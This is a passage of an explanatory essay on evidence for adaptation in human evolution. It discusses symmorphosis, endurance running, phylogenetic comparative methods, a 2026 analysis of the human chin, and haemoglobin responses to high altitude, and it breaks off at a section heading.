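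The reference entry *symmorphosis* summarises the result as a good match for the blood, heart, capillaries and mitochondria but not for the lungs, which have spare capacity. One plausible reason is that training enlarges the heart and increases the number of mitochondria, but adult lungs grow very little, so they may have to be large enough in advance. Another is that spare capacity helps when the air is thin. Weibel (2000), in *Symmorphosis*, allows for a possible safety margin against overload. But unless the hypothesis specifies the size of that margin beforehand, almost any excess can be called a safety margin, and the hypothesis is no longer strict enough to test.

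An efficient body might not have equal capacity at every step of oxygen transport. In a simple model, each step has a resistance of 1/g, where g is its capacity, and the resistances add up. The body uses the fewest resources for a given total resistance when each g is proportional to 1/√c, where c is the amount of resources needed to build and maintain a unit of capacity. A step that needs a quarter as much per unit as the others should then have twice their capacity. Large lungs could therefore be wasteful, or lung tissue could need relatively few resources, and we cannot tell which without knowing c for each step.

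Critics such as the evolutionary physiologist Theodore Garland have also objected that symmorphosis lacks a suitable null hypothesis, a prediction of how well the parts would match if selection had not favoured economy. The parts would match to some extent anyway, because large animals have large hearts and lungs, related species inherit similar proportions, and exercise strengthens several steps at once in the same individual. Weibel himself, in his encyclopedia article *Symmorphosis*, attributes the match to regulated growth and maintenance. If he is right, selection may have produced a general ability to build tissue in response to demand, without setting the size of each part separately.

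Another criticism is that selection favors variants that do better than their rivals, and these may fall well short of the best possible design. Lewens notes that a trait can contribute more to fitness than any other variant that ever existed, even though another plausible variant would have been better. Most body parts also have several jobs. Blood carries heat, waste and hormones as well as oxygen, so the ideal amount for one task may be wrong for another.

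Later measurements in people have shown looser matching than the hypothesis predicts. *Evidence of a metabolic reserve in the skeletal muscle of elderly people* reports that older people's mitochondria could use more oxygen than their circulation delivers. The reverse may be true in endurance athletes, since *Effects of high-intensity interval training with hyperbaric oxygen* cites a study in which their mitochondria, not their oxygen supply, limited oxygen use. *Coupling between skeletal muscle fiber size and capillarization is maintained* found that the maximum oxygen use supported by a single capillary varies more than 100-fold within muscle, although uneven blood flow may compensate for some of this variation.

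The oxygen pathway is clearly an adaptation for delivering oxygen. The measurements support the view that the capacities of most of its parts roughly match, but they do not show that selection set each part's capacity.

### Endurance running

Humans are poor sprinters. According to Bramble and Lieberman's *Endurance running and the evolution of Homo* (2004), elite sprinters reach about 10 metres per second and can hold that speed for less than 15 seconds. Horses and greyhounds can gallop at 15 to 20 metres per second for several minutes. People do much better over long distances. Recreational joggers run at 3.2 to 4.2 metres per second, and a four-legged animal of human weight would be expected to change from a trot to a gallop at about 3.8 metres per second.

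Carrier found this endurance puzzling because human running uses so much energy. By his figures, a runner needs about twice as much oxygen per kilogram and kilometre as a typical mammal of the same size, though Bramble and Lieberman put the excess at about 50 percent. Carrier argued that people could run so far despite using so much energy only if selection for endurance had been strong. He suggested that early hominins (humans and their extinct upright relatives are all hominins) practised persistence hunting, chasing animals through the midday heat until the animals collapsed.

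Sweating and sparse hair are well suited to long runs in hot weather. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Energy Balance of Running*, a horse can lose about 100 grams of water per square metre of skin in an hour and a camel up to 250, while a human easily loses 500. Most mammals rely on panting, which interferes with breathing during a gallop, whereas sweating leaves breathing free. Bare skin also lets moving air carry heat away, while fur traps a still layer of air.

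Human cooling would also suit other activities in hot weather. In a comment published with Carrier's article, the anthropologist Martin Nickels argued that scavenging and short hunts at midday were enough to explain it. Carrier replied that hard exercise can produce nearly ten times as much heat as a large animal absorbs from its surroundings, and that other large savannah mammals did not become naked and sweaty. His first point is good, but the second is weaker because antelopes and humans had different ancestors. Carrier noted that Old World monkeys and apes share our type of nerve-controlled sweat gland, and called early hominins "preadapted" for running.

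The sweat glands are therefore probably an exaptation for running. Their later increase in density, to about ten times that in chimpanzees, looks like an adaptation for cooling. We cannot tell from how well this increase suits running whether the heat came from running, walking or the sun. In simulations by Hora and colleagues, hunters could sometimes overheat their prey by walking, although their success rate was 30 to 74 percent lower than by running. Persistence hunting could therefore have favoured better cooling before hominins ran well.

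A galloping animal takes one breath per stride, because with each stride its trunk bends and its chest absorbs the impact of its front legs. People can take a breath every two or three strides, or vary the pattern. This flexibility helps runners, but it follows from standing upright, which hominins did long before there is any sign of endurance running, so it is a good candidate for an exaptation.

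**Tendons.** The evidence from tendons is better, because walking and running work differently. A walker's body swings over a fairly straight leg like an upside-down pendulum. A runner lands on a bent leg, stretching tendons that then recoil and push the body forward. Bramble and Lieberman report that these springs save about half the energy needed for running but help comparatively little in walking. The most important is the Achilles tendon, which is long in humans and tiny or absent in chimpanzees. Its usefulness in running therefore favours selection for running over selection for walking. It does not show whether the tendon first lengthened for some other reason, and tendons do not fossilise.

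The gluteus maximus, a large buttock muscle, stops the trunk from pitching forward. Bramble and Lieberman point out that it works hard at all running speeds but not during walking on level ground, which counts against walking as the explanation for its size. In later recordings, however, its activity varied more with the speed and intensity of a movement than with the gait. Sprinting and climbing also use it heavily, so its fit to endurance running does not show whether it is an adaptation for that activity or an exaptation.

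Bramble and Lieberman list 26 skeletal features in all and mark whether each helps walking, running or both. Some of the others are even harder to interpret:

| Trait | Benefit in running | Other possible explanation | Does the fit point to selection for running? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long legs | Longer strides | Faster economical walking | No, it suits both equally well |
| Large leg and spine joints | Spread landing forces, which are about twice those of walking | Long-distance walking | Weakly |
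| Short toes | Less weight to swing at the end of the leg | A steadier push-off in walking | Weakly |
| Arched foot | Returns about 17 percent of the energy of each step | A stiffer foot for walking | Yes for its springiness, no for the arch itself |
| Large balance canals in the inner ear | Better sensing of the head's pitching | Other fast movements | Only to fast movement in general |
| Shoulders free of the head | Arms can counter the swing of the legs | Throwing, or less climbing | No |

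Counting all 26 features as separate evidence would exaggerate the case, since many would change together if hominins simply became larger or spent less time in trees. Bramble and Lieberman's best argument is that several features, especially the springs, have little use in walking. They accept that it is harder to explain why early humans ran. Scavenging is one possibility, because a fast runner could reach a carcass before other scavengers.

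### Whether hunting by running pays

Travis Pickering and Henry Bunn objected in 2007 that modern hunter-gatherers rarely hunt by running, and that early humans probably lacked the mental ability to track prey that had run out of sight. In *The evolution of endurance running and the tyranny of ethnography* (2007), Lieberman, Bramble and colleagues replied that many carnivores with much smaller brains can track. They also argued that bows, dogs and other recent inventions had made such hunts unnecessary. About half of one set of hunts observed in the Kalahari succeeded, and running yielded about 70 percent more meat per day than bow hunting.

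Morin and Winterhalder have since shown that the practice used to be far more common. They searched more than 8,000 travellers' accounts, reports and other documents and found 391 descriptions of people wearing down prey, from 272 places. About 86 percent date from before 1950. Such a search might mislead by finding only the societies that hunted this way, but surveys in western North America also covered societies that did not. Anthropologists there asked about a standard list of customs in the 1930s and 1940s, and 114 of the 141 societies asked about such hunts had practised them. In the 71 cases where Morin and Winterhalder could estimate the energy gained per hour, the estimates largely overlapped with those for other hunting methods.

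These estimates have limits. The sources seldom recorded failures, so Morin and Winterhalder assumed a success rate of 75 percent. Lowering it to 50 percent reduced the overlap but did not eliminate it. About 31 percent of the descriptions are of hunts in snow, where hunters often had snowshoes or skis and sweating mattered much less.

The study largely rebuts the objection that hunting on foot in this way was too rare or too inefficient to matter, but it is much weaker evidence about how human endurance arose. We would expect later people to hunt this way whether selection had favoured running because it helped with hunting, or people had become good runners for some other reason and then found that they could catch deer by running. The likelihood ratio between these two explanations is therefore probably not much above 1.

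Evidence from the time of early *Homo* would be more useful, but it is hard to interpret. In 2010 Bunn and Pickering argued that the ages of antelopes butchered by early humans ruled out endurance hunting, because they expected endurance hunters to catch mainly young and old animals. The hunters Morin and Winterhalder studied took animals of many ages, which weakens this argument. Lieberman and Bramble (2007), in *The Evolution of Marathon Running*, date upright walking to about 6 million years ago and the first skeletal signs of endurance running to about 2 million, so running ability was not an automatic result of walking upright. It could still have been a side effect of selection for walking longer distances, which may have begun at about the same time as running.

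## Evidence from comparing species

If a trait evolved through selection for a particular task, it should be more common in species that face the task than in species that do not. Biologists have compared species in this way since Darwin. Such a comparison can support or weaken an explanation, but its strength as evidence is easy to overestimate.

### Comparing two species

Suppose a physiologist expects high-altitude animals to have more haemoglobin. She measures ten animals from a mountain species and ten from a lowland relative, and the mountain animals have significantly more. Garland and Adolph (1994) argue in *Why Not to Do Two-Species Comparative Studies* that this result is very weak evidence of adaptation to altitude.

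When an experimenter randomly splits rats from one population into two groups, the groups should be alike unless the treatment has an effect. Two species, however, will differ in almost any trait if the samples are large enough, because drift alone separates populations that no longer interbreed. If a highland species is predicted to have more haemoglobin than a lowland one, chance will give the predicted result half the time, whereas scientists usually accept only a 5 percent risk of such a false positive. Even if selection at altitude were certain to raise haemoglobin, the predicted result would be only twice as likely with selection as without it. This likelihood ratio of 2 would raise a 30 percent probability of selection to 46 percent.

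Measuring more animals gives a more accurate average for each species but doesn't solve the problem, because there are still only two averages, and a straight line passes through any two points. The species also differ in diet, predators, ancestry and much else. Garland and Adolph compare this to giving a treatment only to male rats and using only females as controls. A biologist comparing only two species also can't tell which one changed. The mountain species may have gained haemoglobin or the lowland species may have lost it, and telling which requires at least one more distantly related species.

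Physiological traits are rarely independent, which limits the value of predicting several of them in advance. An animal with a larger heart, for instance, is likely to have more stamina too. If the traits were independent, five predictions that each had an even chance of being right would all be correct by chance only once in 32 attempts.

Garland and Adolph checked five years of the journal *Physiological Zoology* and found 49 articles that compared two species, 18 of which drew conclusions about adaptation. They suspected that many of these conclusions were right, partly because physiologists like to study species from extreme environments, where selection is likely to be strong.

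### Why related species are not independent

Including more related species in a comparison adds less evidence than it seems to. All mammals produce milk and have three small bones in each middle ear, but they inherited both features from the same ancestors, so the thousands of mammal species are not thousands of separate pieces of evidence that ear bones help with suckling.

Felsenstein (1985), in *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method*, showed how badly treating related species as independent can mislead a statistical test. In one example, there are two species, one of which happens to have both a larger body and a larger brain, and each gives rise to 100 species that closely resemble it. A biologist who samples 50 of the 200 will probably find a significant correlation between brain and body size, although the sample contains little more information than the original two species. In another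 example, Felsenstein simulated two traits that changed at random and independently of each other in 40 species, which formed two groups of 20 close relatives. An ordinary test found a significant relationship between the traits because it treated the species as 40 independent data points, when they were worth only about 3.

Felsenstein's solution was to analyse the differences that arose after lineages separated, which he called independent contrasts. Garland and Adolph illustrate the method with three bears. The numbers on this tree are millions of years:

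```
          3           2
     ┌───────── A ┬─────── polar bear
     │            └─────── grizzly bear
 ────┤
     └──────────────────── black bear
                5
```

| | Body mass (kg) | Home range (km²) |
|---|---|---|
| Polar bear | 265 | 116 |
| Grizzly bear | 251 | 83 |
| Black bear | 93 | 57 |

The calculation starts with the closest relatives, polar bears and grizzlies. Polar bears are 14 kilograms heavier and have ranges 33 square kilometres larger. These differences arose after the two species separated, so they do not depend on anything that happened to black bears.

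The biologist then replaces the pair with an estimate of their ancestor, A. The two branches are equally long, so a simple average of the pair's values for each trait gives the estimate, 258 kilograms and 99.5 square kilometres. Ancestor A exceeds the black bear by 165 kilograms and 42.5 square kilometres.

Lineages that separated earlier have had more time to diverge. The method assumes that traits change at random, so the typical difference grows with the square root of time. The branches between polar bears and grizzlies add up to 4, and dividing the differences between the two species by the square root of 4 gives contrasts of 7 for mass and 16.5 for range. The branches between A and the black bear add up to 8, plus 1 because A is an estimate, and dividing their differences by the square root of 9 gives contrasts of 55 for mass and 14.2 for range.

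The three species yield two independent contrasts. The correlation between mass and range is 0.87 for the three bears but 0.74 for the contrasts. The first figure is higher partly because the two heavy bears with large ranges are close relatives. Two contrasts are far too few to support a conclusion, but the same steps work on a tree of any size. The correction can also strengthen a correlation, as it does slightly among 14 species of *Anolis* lizards, where those with longer hind legs for their size also run faster for their size.

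The method needs an accurate tree with accurate branch lengths, and it assumes that traits change at random, which Felsenstein doubted. For biologists without a good tree, he described a student's suggestion to compare pairs of close relatives, such as two seals, two whales and two bats, and count how many pairs differ in the predicted direction. This discards at least half the data, but the pairs are independent.

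### What corrected comparisons leave open

Independent contrasts may show that two traits increased together in many lineages. *What Does the Comparative Method Reveal About Adaptation?* (Leroi, Rose and Lauder, 1994) describes three ways this could happen. Selection may have favoured only one trait, and the genes that increased it also increased the other. One trait may affect how the other develops, so that selection on the first changes both, but selection on the second does not. Or selection may have favoured each trait separately, with no genetic link between them.

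All three can produce the same species averages. A biologist using Lande's equation can estimate the response from those averages, but not the genetic covariances or the selection gradients, which leaves one equation with two unknowns. Correcting for ancestry makes the estimate of the response more reliable but doesn't provide either unknown.

Several explanations can fit the relationship between brain and body size in mammals. Across the orders of placental mammals, brain size increases roughly in proportion to body size raised to a power between 0.67 and 0.75. Among closer relatives the power is sometimes smaller. Lande used genetic measurements from laboratory mice to calculate that selection on body size alone could produce a power of about 0.37, while selection on brain size alone would produce one closer to 0.67. The geneticists Bruce Riska and William Atchley later argued that selection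 on body size could explain both values if it acted on different stages of growth. All three had to assume that the genetic link between brain and body size in somewhat inbred mice also held in other mammals.

Comparing species can also hide a real trade-off. Within outbred laboratory populations of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, flies that reproduce more when young tend to die sooner. Researchers did not find this trade-off when they compared different *Drosophila* species in the laboratory. Leroi and colleagues suggest that some species may be better suited to laboratory life, and so both live longer and lay more eggs there.

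Leroi and colleagues recommend measuring genetic covariances and selection in several related species, then using the species' evolutionary tree to infer how these have changed. *Adaptation and the comparative method*, part of a debate in *Trends in Ecology and Evolution*, accepts that some criticisms of the comparative method are serious but argues that newer statistical methods, designed for studying adaptation, overcome them. Better models of how traits change are useful but cannot recover genetic covariances from species averages. Garland, Bennett and Rezende (2005), in *Phylogenetic approaches in comparative physiology*, defend the use of evolutionary trees while agreeing that the resulting evidence is purely correlational.

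Repeated evolution is the best answer to the objection. Toe fringes have evolved at least 26 times in seven lizard families, and their form generally matches the ground the lizards live on. An accidental genetic tie is unlikely to have produced the same match so often. Leroi and colleagues accept that such a pattern may be evidence of a causal link with the environment, though it does not explain the exact shape of each fringe. Lizards that all inherited the same genetic tie could still evolve the same match repeatedly, so the evidence is stronger when the lineages are distantly related and develop differently.

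### Traits found only in humans

A trait found only in humans evolved once, so there are no independent cases to compare. After our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, they began to walk upright, their brains grew, their teeth shrank, and they learned to cook and to speak. Any uniquely human trait evolved on the same branch of the tree as all of these changes, and that coincidence does not show which of them, if any, explains it.

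Leroi and colleagues describe the same problem in climbing salamanders of the genus *Aneides*, whose unusual ankle bones biologists had interpreted as an adaptation for climbing. Because the bones and the climbing habit each arose only once, on the same branch of the evolutionary tree, many explanations could account for them appearing together.

Biologists can test whether a trait changed unusually fast in one lineage. Garland and Adolph describe such a test on ringtails, small relatives of the raccoon. Heavier animals normally use more oxygen at rest. Desert ringtails are slightly heavier than mountain ringtails but use less oxygen, and the gap is larger than differences among their relatives would predict. Selection for a slow metabolism in the desert could explain this, but the comparison alone does not show which population changed.

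A trait like the chin is also hard to study by comparing species, because no other species has it. Biologists can get around this by dividing the trait into measurements they can also take in other species.

### The 2026 study of the chin

In other apes, the front of the lower jaw slopes backwards below the teeth, but in humans the lower edge projects forwards. In *Is the human chin a spandrel?*, von Cramon-Taubadel, Scott and colleagues (2026) examined 532 adult skulls with their lower jaws, from 15 kinds of ape including humans. They calculated 46 distances between landmarks on each specimen, 22 on the skull and 24 on the lower jaw, including nine that describe the chin region. They used a family tree built from genetic data to estimate each ancestor's average measurements, again assuming that traits change at random.

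They began by testing whether drift could explain the changes. Drift typically moves the average of a trait by about √(V_A × t / N) in t generations, so the square of the change, divided by V_A × t / N, should average 1. With 46 traits, and after allowing for the covariances between them, the total should average 46:

D = (N / t) × Δz′ G⁻¹ Δz

Here Δz is the list of changes in the traits, Δz′ is the same list written as a row, and G⁻¹ is the inverse of the genetic covariance matrix. Drift alone would usually keep D between about 30 and 65. On the branch from the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees to living humans, D was 120, and it was still 94 with a low estimate of past population size. No other branch was consistently faster than expected from drift, and most were slower, which suggests that selection usually kept ape skulls from changing.

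The team then solved Lande's equation backwards to estimate the selection gradient for each distance on the human branch. If selection had favoured the chin itself, the gradients and the actual changes in all nine distances should be in the predicted directions.

In the table, the "nerve hole" is a small opening on the outside of the jaw through which a nerve passes. The "shelf" is a ridge of bone across the inside of the jaw and is much reduced in humans. The team analysed logarithms of the measurements, so the percentages may not match changes in millimetres.

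| Distance | Prediction | Gradient | Change in average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the tooth-bearing part | Shorter | −340 | −4.3% |
| Height of the jaw at the midline | Shorter | −244 | −13.2% |
| Nerve hole to bottom of midline | Longer | +173 | +1.7% |
| Front teeth to nerve hole | Shorter | +47, not significant | −5.9% |
| Front of front teeth to shelf | Shorter | +40, not significant | −7.3% |
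| Nerve hole to shelf | Shorter | +25, not significant | −1.2% |
| Back of front teeth to shelf | Shorter | +131 | −5.9% |
| Shelf to bottom of midline | Shorter | +66 | −10.2% |
| Shelf to back corner of jaw | Longer | +184 | −3.9% |

Three distances fitted direct selection, three had no significant gradient, and three changed in the opposite direction to their gradient.

The distance from the shelf to the bottom of the midline shrank by 10.2 percent, as it should have if selection had favoured a chin. But its gradient is positive (95 percent confidence interval 20 to 110), which means that a longer distance would have raised fitness if the other 45 distances had stayed the same. Without the gradient, the shrinkage would have counted as evidence that selection favoured a chin.

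The distance could have shrunk anyway, just as arms lengthened in the earlier example even when longer arms reduced fitness. If the distance is genetically tied to jaw height, for instance, strong selection for a shallower jaw would shorten the distance too.

Von Cramon-Taubadel and colleagues conclude that the chin evolved largely as a byproduct. In their account, selection favoured smaller front teeth, a shorter face, and skull changes associated with upright walking and a larger brain. The part of the jaw that holds the teeth retreated while the lower edge stayed further forward, until it projected.

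### How strong the evidence for a byproduct is

The paper's explanation of the three mismatched distances is partly wrong. According to the paper, a trait that changes against its gradient has no relationship with fitness. In Lande's equation, a nonzero gradient means the trait does affect fitness, and a mismatch means selection on other traits outweighed this effect. The paper's conclusion still holds for the distance from the shelf to the bottom of the midline, because selection did not favour its shrinking. But the distance from the shelf to the back corner of the jaw has a gradient in the direction the direct-selection hypothesis predicts. Four of the nine gradients therefore agree with that hypothesis, although only three of those four distances changed as it predicts.

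The three non-significant gradients are also inconclusive. The confidence interval for the distance from the front teeth to the nerve hole runs from −101 to +195, so selection on it could have been as strong as on some of the distances with significant gradients.

By the same standard, direct selection fitted three of the nine distances in the chin region, 9 of the other 15 jaw distances, and 9 of the 22 skull distances. The chin region's share is lower than that of the rest of the jaw, but about the same as that of the skull. Many of the nine distances also share a landmark, so they are not nine independent tests.

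Two of the three directly selected distances fit easily with the chin being a byproduct. Selection for smaller teeth and a lighter jaw would shorten the tooth-bearing part and reduce the jaw's height whether or not a chin was useful. The third distance, from the nerve hole to the bottom of the midline, lengthened, which is harder to explain this way because it involves the position of the lower edge. The team suggest that the lower edge may have had to stay forward for mechanical reasons. If so, selection helped produce the chin by keeping its base in place, even if it never favoured the projection itself.

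The team did not have genetic covariances for apes, so they used the covariances observed among individuals and assumed a heritability of 0.4. Earlier studies suggest that this substitution often works for the shapes of bones. But calculating each gradient requires inverting the whole covariance matrix, which can magnify small errors. The confidence intervals come from resampling the average measurements, so they do not include uncertainty about the covariances.

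The study compares living humans with an estimated ancestor from millions of years ago and includes no fossils from the time between. The front of the jaw began to become more upright early in hominin evolution, but the chin appears only in modern humans. Averaging over the whole branch could therefore hide a short, late period of selection for the chin. Fossils may also change the explanation of the shrinking face. In *המוח גדל והפנים הצטמצמו* ("The brain grew and the face shrank"), the journalist Yogev Israeli (2026) reports on an analysis of dozens of fossil skulls that gives chance mutations, biological constraints and culture a much larger role in brain growth and facial shrinkage. If so, the chin could be a byproduct of changes that selection only partly caused.

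The nine distances had to be measurable in every ape, so they leave out the foremost point of the human chin. The drift test combines all 46 distances, so it is even less specific to the chin. It shows that the skull and jaw as a whole changed too fast for drift, but the chin's projection could still have evolved by drift.

Von Cramon-Taubadel has made stronger claims in public. In the University at Buffalo's *Keep your chin up* (2026), she says the chin "evolved largely by accident". That is reasonable if "accident" means a side effect, but the study does not show that the chin arose by chance. In the university's *Why are humans the only species with a chin?* (2026), she says "structurally, we have to have a chin". The study does not establish this claim, which resembles the architectural necessity that Olson rejected. Neanderthals also walked upright and had large brains, but by most definitions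 they had no chin.

The study makes it unlikely that selection for a chin reshaped the whole front of the jaw. It is weaker evidence about the final projection, which may have been entirely a side effect or partly a result of selection.

### Other explanations of the chin

Some biologists think the chin strengthens the jaw against the stress of chewing. In computer models, the front of the jaw deforms less when it has a chin, which partly supports this idea. But a chin does not protect against wishboning, in which the two sides of the jaw bend apart, and which is an important source of strain in some monkeys. The timing also fits the idea poorly, because the chin appeared in a lineage whose teeth had been shrinking and whose food had become easier to chew. Von Cramon-Taubadel and colleagues think the chin now helps to support the jaw as the tooth-bearing part continues to shrink. If the chin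 began as a byproduct, this use would also make it an exaptation.

Another proposal is that speech produced the chin. The tongue muscles attach to the inside of the jaw, and their repeated pull might have changed how the bone grew. Von Cramon-Taubadel and colleagues find no strong support for speech as the main cause but do not rule out that it contributed. Early modern humans had pronounced chins even though their jaws and teeth were often larger than ours, so small teeth may not fully explain the chin.

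Sexual selection could have favoured the chin if it signalled a good mate. This might explain why men's and women's chins differ in shape, but hormones that affect the rest of the face could produce the same difference even if chin shape had no effect on mate choice.

One byproduct explanation of the chin is that it makes room for the tongue. As the human face moved back under the braincase and the neck became upright, the space behind the mouth narrowed, but the tongue did not shrink to match. Moving the front of the lower jaw forwards, along with the muscles attached to it, would help keep the airway open.

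In *Short Faces, Big Tongues*, Coquerelle, Prados-Frutos and colleagues (2013) examined scans of 34 children from birth to about five and a half years and of 8 chimpanzee fetuses. The lower front of the jaw moved forwards as the space for the tongue narrowed, both in children during their first year and in chimpanzees between about the 18th and 29th weeks of gestation. After that, the children's chins became more prominent, while the chimpanzee fetuses' faces began to rotate forwards and their airways widened. When the team removed the effects of growth in size, a narrower airway was still associated with a more prominent chin.

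This shows that the airway and the front of the jaw change together, but not that one causes the other, and eight fetuses are a small sample. The 2026 study cannot separate this explanation from one based on smaller teeth, because it found direct selection for a shorter tooth-bearing part of the jaw as well as for a more bent skull base and a shorter face, which would crowd the tongue. Tongues do not fossilise, so nobody can measure directly whether extinct hominins without chins had more room for theirs.

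## Evidence from fitness and physiology in living people

Biologists can observe selection directly in a living population by checking whether people who differ in a trait also differ in how many children they have.

### Measuring selection with a regression

The standard method comes from Lande and Arnold (1983), in *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters*. They fitted an equation that predicts each individual's relative fitness from several traits at once:

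w = a + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + … + error

Here w is an individual's number of offspring divided by the population average, z₁ and z₂ are the individual's measurements, and a is a constant. Each β is a selection gradient, as in Lande's earlier equation. If the gradient for haemoglobin were −0.01 per gram per litre, a person with 10 g/L more haemoglobin than someone whose other measurements were the same would have fewer children on average, by a tenth of the population average.

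A straight line cannot show that an intermediate value is best, so biologists often add the square of each trait to the regression. If the coefficient of the square is negative and the fitted curve peaks within the population's range, selection is stabilising, meaning it favours intermediate values. In *Measuring Selection on Physiology in the Wild and Manipulating Phenotypes*, Husak (2016) reports that studies of wild animals detect stabilising selection no more often than selection for extremes, although biologists once expected stabilising selection to be the most common kind. He attributes this partly to the studies usually being too small to detect a curve. Few of them measured physiological traits.

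Unmeasured traits can distort a gradient, as leg length did for arms in the earlier example. Biologists therefore treat gradients as tentative claims about causes, to be tested by altering the trait, as Moorad (2024) notes in *Measuring Selection for Quantitative Traits in Human Populations*. Such experiments are rarely possible with people.

The environment causes a different problem. Suppose height has a variance of 1, half from genes and half from childhood nutrition. Each unit of nutrition adds 0.2 to relative fitness, and height itself has no effect. Taller people will have more children on average, and the regression will give height a gradient of 0.1. Multiplying this by the genetic variance of 0.5 gives a predicted increase in height of 0.05 in the next generation. But selection will not change height, because the genes for height are unrelated to the number of children.

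Including nutrition in the regression would solve the problem if it had been measured. Another solution is to use data on relatives to estimate how the genetic part of a trait varies with fitness. Stinchcombe, Simonsen and Blows (2014) point out that this method, unlike selection gradients, cannot separate selection on the trait from selection on correlated traits.

Even a perfectly measured selection gradient shows only how a trait affects fitness now, not why it spread. An adaptation can also have a gradient of zero, because once selection has brought a trait to its best value, small changes in either direction have almost no effect on fitness.

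### How the body responds to thin air

Haemoglobin at high altitude shows how hard it is to get from a useful-looking response to a claim about selection. When someone from the lowlands climbs to a high plateau, the concentration of haemoglobin in their blood rises in several steps, which Storz (2021), in *High-Altitude Adaptation*, describes:

1. Each breath brings in less oxygen, so haemoglobin leaves the lungs carrying less of it.
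2. Within days the body sheds some plasma, the liquid part of blood, which concentrates the red cells that remain.
3. Cells in the kidney make a protein called HIF all the time. An enzyme encoded by the gene *EGLN1* normally uses oxygen to mark HIF for destruction. When oxygen is scarce, HIF accumulates.
4. One form of HIF, part of which the gene *EPAS1* encodes, increases production of the hormone erythropoietin.
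5. Erythropoietin makes the bone marrow produce more red cells, and over some weeks the total amount of haemoglobin in the body rises.

More oxygen then reaches the kidney, which weakens the signal.

The rise in haemoglobin at high altitude restores the oxygen content of the blood. Roche, Baniya and colleagues (2024), in *Marked hemoglobin mass expansion and plasma volume contraction in Sherpas*, measured Nepalese lowlanders in Kathmandu, at 1,400 metres, and after about six weeks at Everest Base Camp, at 5,400 metres. Haemoglobin rose from 146 to 190 g/L, while the share of it carrying oxygen fell from 95 to 80 percent. Multiplying the two gives 139 g/L of oxygen-carrying haemoglobin in Kathmandu and 152 g/L at Base Camp. Without the extra haemoglobin, the Base Camp figure would have been 117 g/L.

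The rise in haemoglobin at altitude may not increase the supply of oxygen to tissues, although by the argument from design it looks like an adaptation. The supply depends on how fast blood flows as well as how much oxygen it contains, and extra red cells thicken blood, which can slow its flow. If haemoglobin rose by 30 percent and flow fell by 25 percent, the supply would be 1.3 × 0.75, or 97.5 percent of what it had been. Storz notes that the extra haemoglobin does not restore a person's maximum rate of oxygen use to its sea-level value.

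Very thick blood is harmful. *Phenotypic plasticity and genetic adaptation* reports hemoglobin concentrations of up to 270 g/L in Andean highlanders and links such extremes to heart strain and chronic mountain sickness. In pregnancy, thick blood flows more slowly through the artery that supplies the womb, which raises the risk of stillbirth, early birth and low birth weight.

The effect of a moderate increase in haemoglobin is less certain. Roche and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers lowered the haemoglobin of acclimatised lowlanders at altitude. The lowlanders' exercise capacity did not improve, and in some cases it fell.

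### A response that may have evolved to correct anaemia

*Phenotypic plasticity and genetic adaptation* suggests that the rise in haemoglobin at high altitude may be a "misdirected response". The response could have evolved to correct anaemia. When the kidney's own tissue lacks oxygen, it stimulates red cell production, whatever the cause. Near sea level, a common cause is a shortage of red cells from bleeding or a poor diet, and making more returns the blood to its normal thickness. Newcomers to high altitude already have a normal number of red cells, so the same response makes their blood thicker than normal.

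If this account is right, the response is an adaptation for correcting anaemia. At altitude, it is an exaptation if it helps and a harmful byproduct if it does not.

*Detecting anaemia at high altitude* confirms that one pathway responds to blood loss, to a lack of nutrients and to altitude. It is therefore possible that anaemia shaped the pathway, but this evidence doesn't show that it did. The pathway is about 550 million years old and also regulates haemoglobin in fish, some of which live in water that is short of oxygen, so low environmental oxygen may also have helped shape it.

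The blood vessels of the lungs, which narrow where oxygen is low, are a clearer case of a misdirected response. At sea level, this usefully diverts blood from poorly ventilated parts of the lung to parts with more air. At altitude, the whole lung is short of oxygen, so vessels narrow throughout it, which raises pressure that strains the heart and can force fluid into the air spaces. Many mammals and birds native to high altitude have a weaker response or none.

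### Tibetan and Andean highlanders

In 1998 the anthropologist Cynthia Beall and colleagues compared Tibetans with Aymara people in Bolivia, all living at around 4,000 metres, after screening out people with iron deficiency. Haemoglobin averaged 156 g/L in Tibetan men and 192 in Aymara men, and 142 in Tibetan women and 178 in Aymara women. The Tibetan figures were close to those of Americans at sea level. Very high values are also less common in Tibet. *High altitude polycythemia and its maladaptive mechanisms* gives rates of excessive red-cell production of 2.4 percent in Lhasa and 4.5 percent in Peruvians at a similar altitude. The rate reaches 44 percent in the Peruvian town of La Rinconada, but the town is 1,500 metres higher.

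If the sea-level haemoglobin concentration is best everywhere, selection at altitude should favour genes that cancel the rise altitude causes. For example, if the best value is 140 g/L and altitude adds 30 g/L, selection would favour genes that subtract 30 g/L, and highlanders would end up at 140 g/L, like lowlanders at sea level. Biologists call this genetic compensation. A trait can therefore look unchanged because selection has acted on it.

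A variant of *EPAS1* is the best candidate for such a gene. Storz reports that the variant makes up about 75 percent of copies of the gene in Tibetans and 1 percent in Han Chinese, and that it explains about half of an 11 g/L difference in haemoglobin between Tibetan and Han women. The evidence that selection spread the variant comes from genome scans.

Comparing populations at altitude mixes the effects of genes with those of a lifetime in thin air. *Human adaptation to high‐altitude* (Getu, Ilardo and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of how strongly Andean highlanders breathe when oxygen falls. Almost all children under 12 responded strongly, but every adult over 22 had a weak response. The researchers concluded that the weak response, long considered an inherited Andean trait, came mainly from growing up at altitude.

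Roche and colleagues tried to avoid this problem. They compared lowlanders with Sherpas, a people of Tibetan origin, when both groups were living near Kathmandu and again after they had lived and worked together at Base Camp.

| | Sherpas | Lowlanders |
|---|---|---|
| Haemoglobin in Kathmandu (g/L) | 146 | 146 |
| Haemoglobin after six weeks at 5,400 m (g/L) | 182 | 190 |
| Gain in total haemoglobin (g) | 225 | 252 |
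| Loss of plasma (litres) | 0.67 | 0.81 |

Both groups also produced similar amounts of erythropoietin. Roche and colleagues conclude that Sherpas do not respond in a fundamentally different way. They add that earlier studies often compared Tibetans with Andeans or Han Chinese, whose haemoglobin concentrations are unusually high. In one meta-analysis, haemoglobin averaged 164 g/L in North Americans living between 3,000 and 4,000 metres and 163 g/L in Tibetans.

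The study refutes the idea that Sherpas barely respond to altitude, but it is too small to rule out a moderate difference between their response and that of lowlanders. It measured changes at six weeks in only 15 Sherpas and 16 lowlanders, all men. Haemoglobin rose 7.5 g/L less in the Sherpas than in the lowlanders, but given the spread of the results, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about −2 to 17 g/L. That range includes the 11 g/L difference between Tibetan and Han women.

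### Births among Tibetan women

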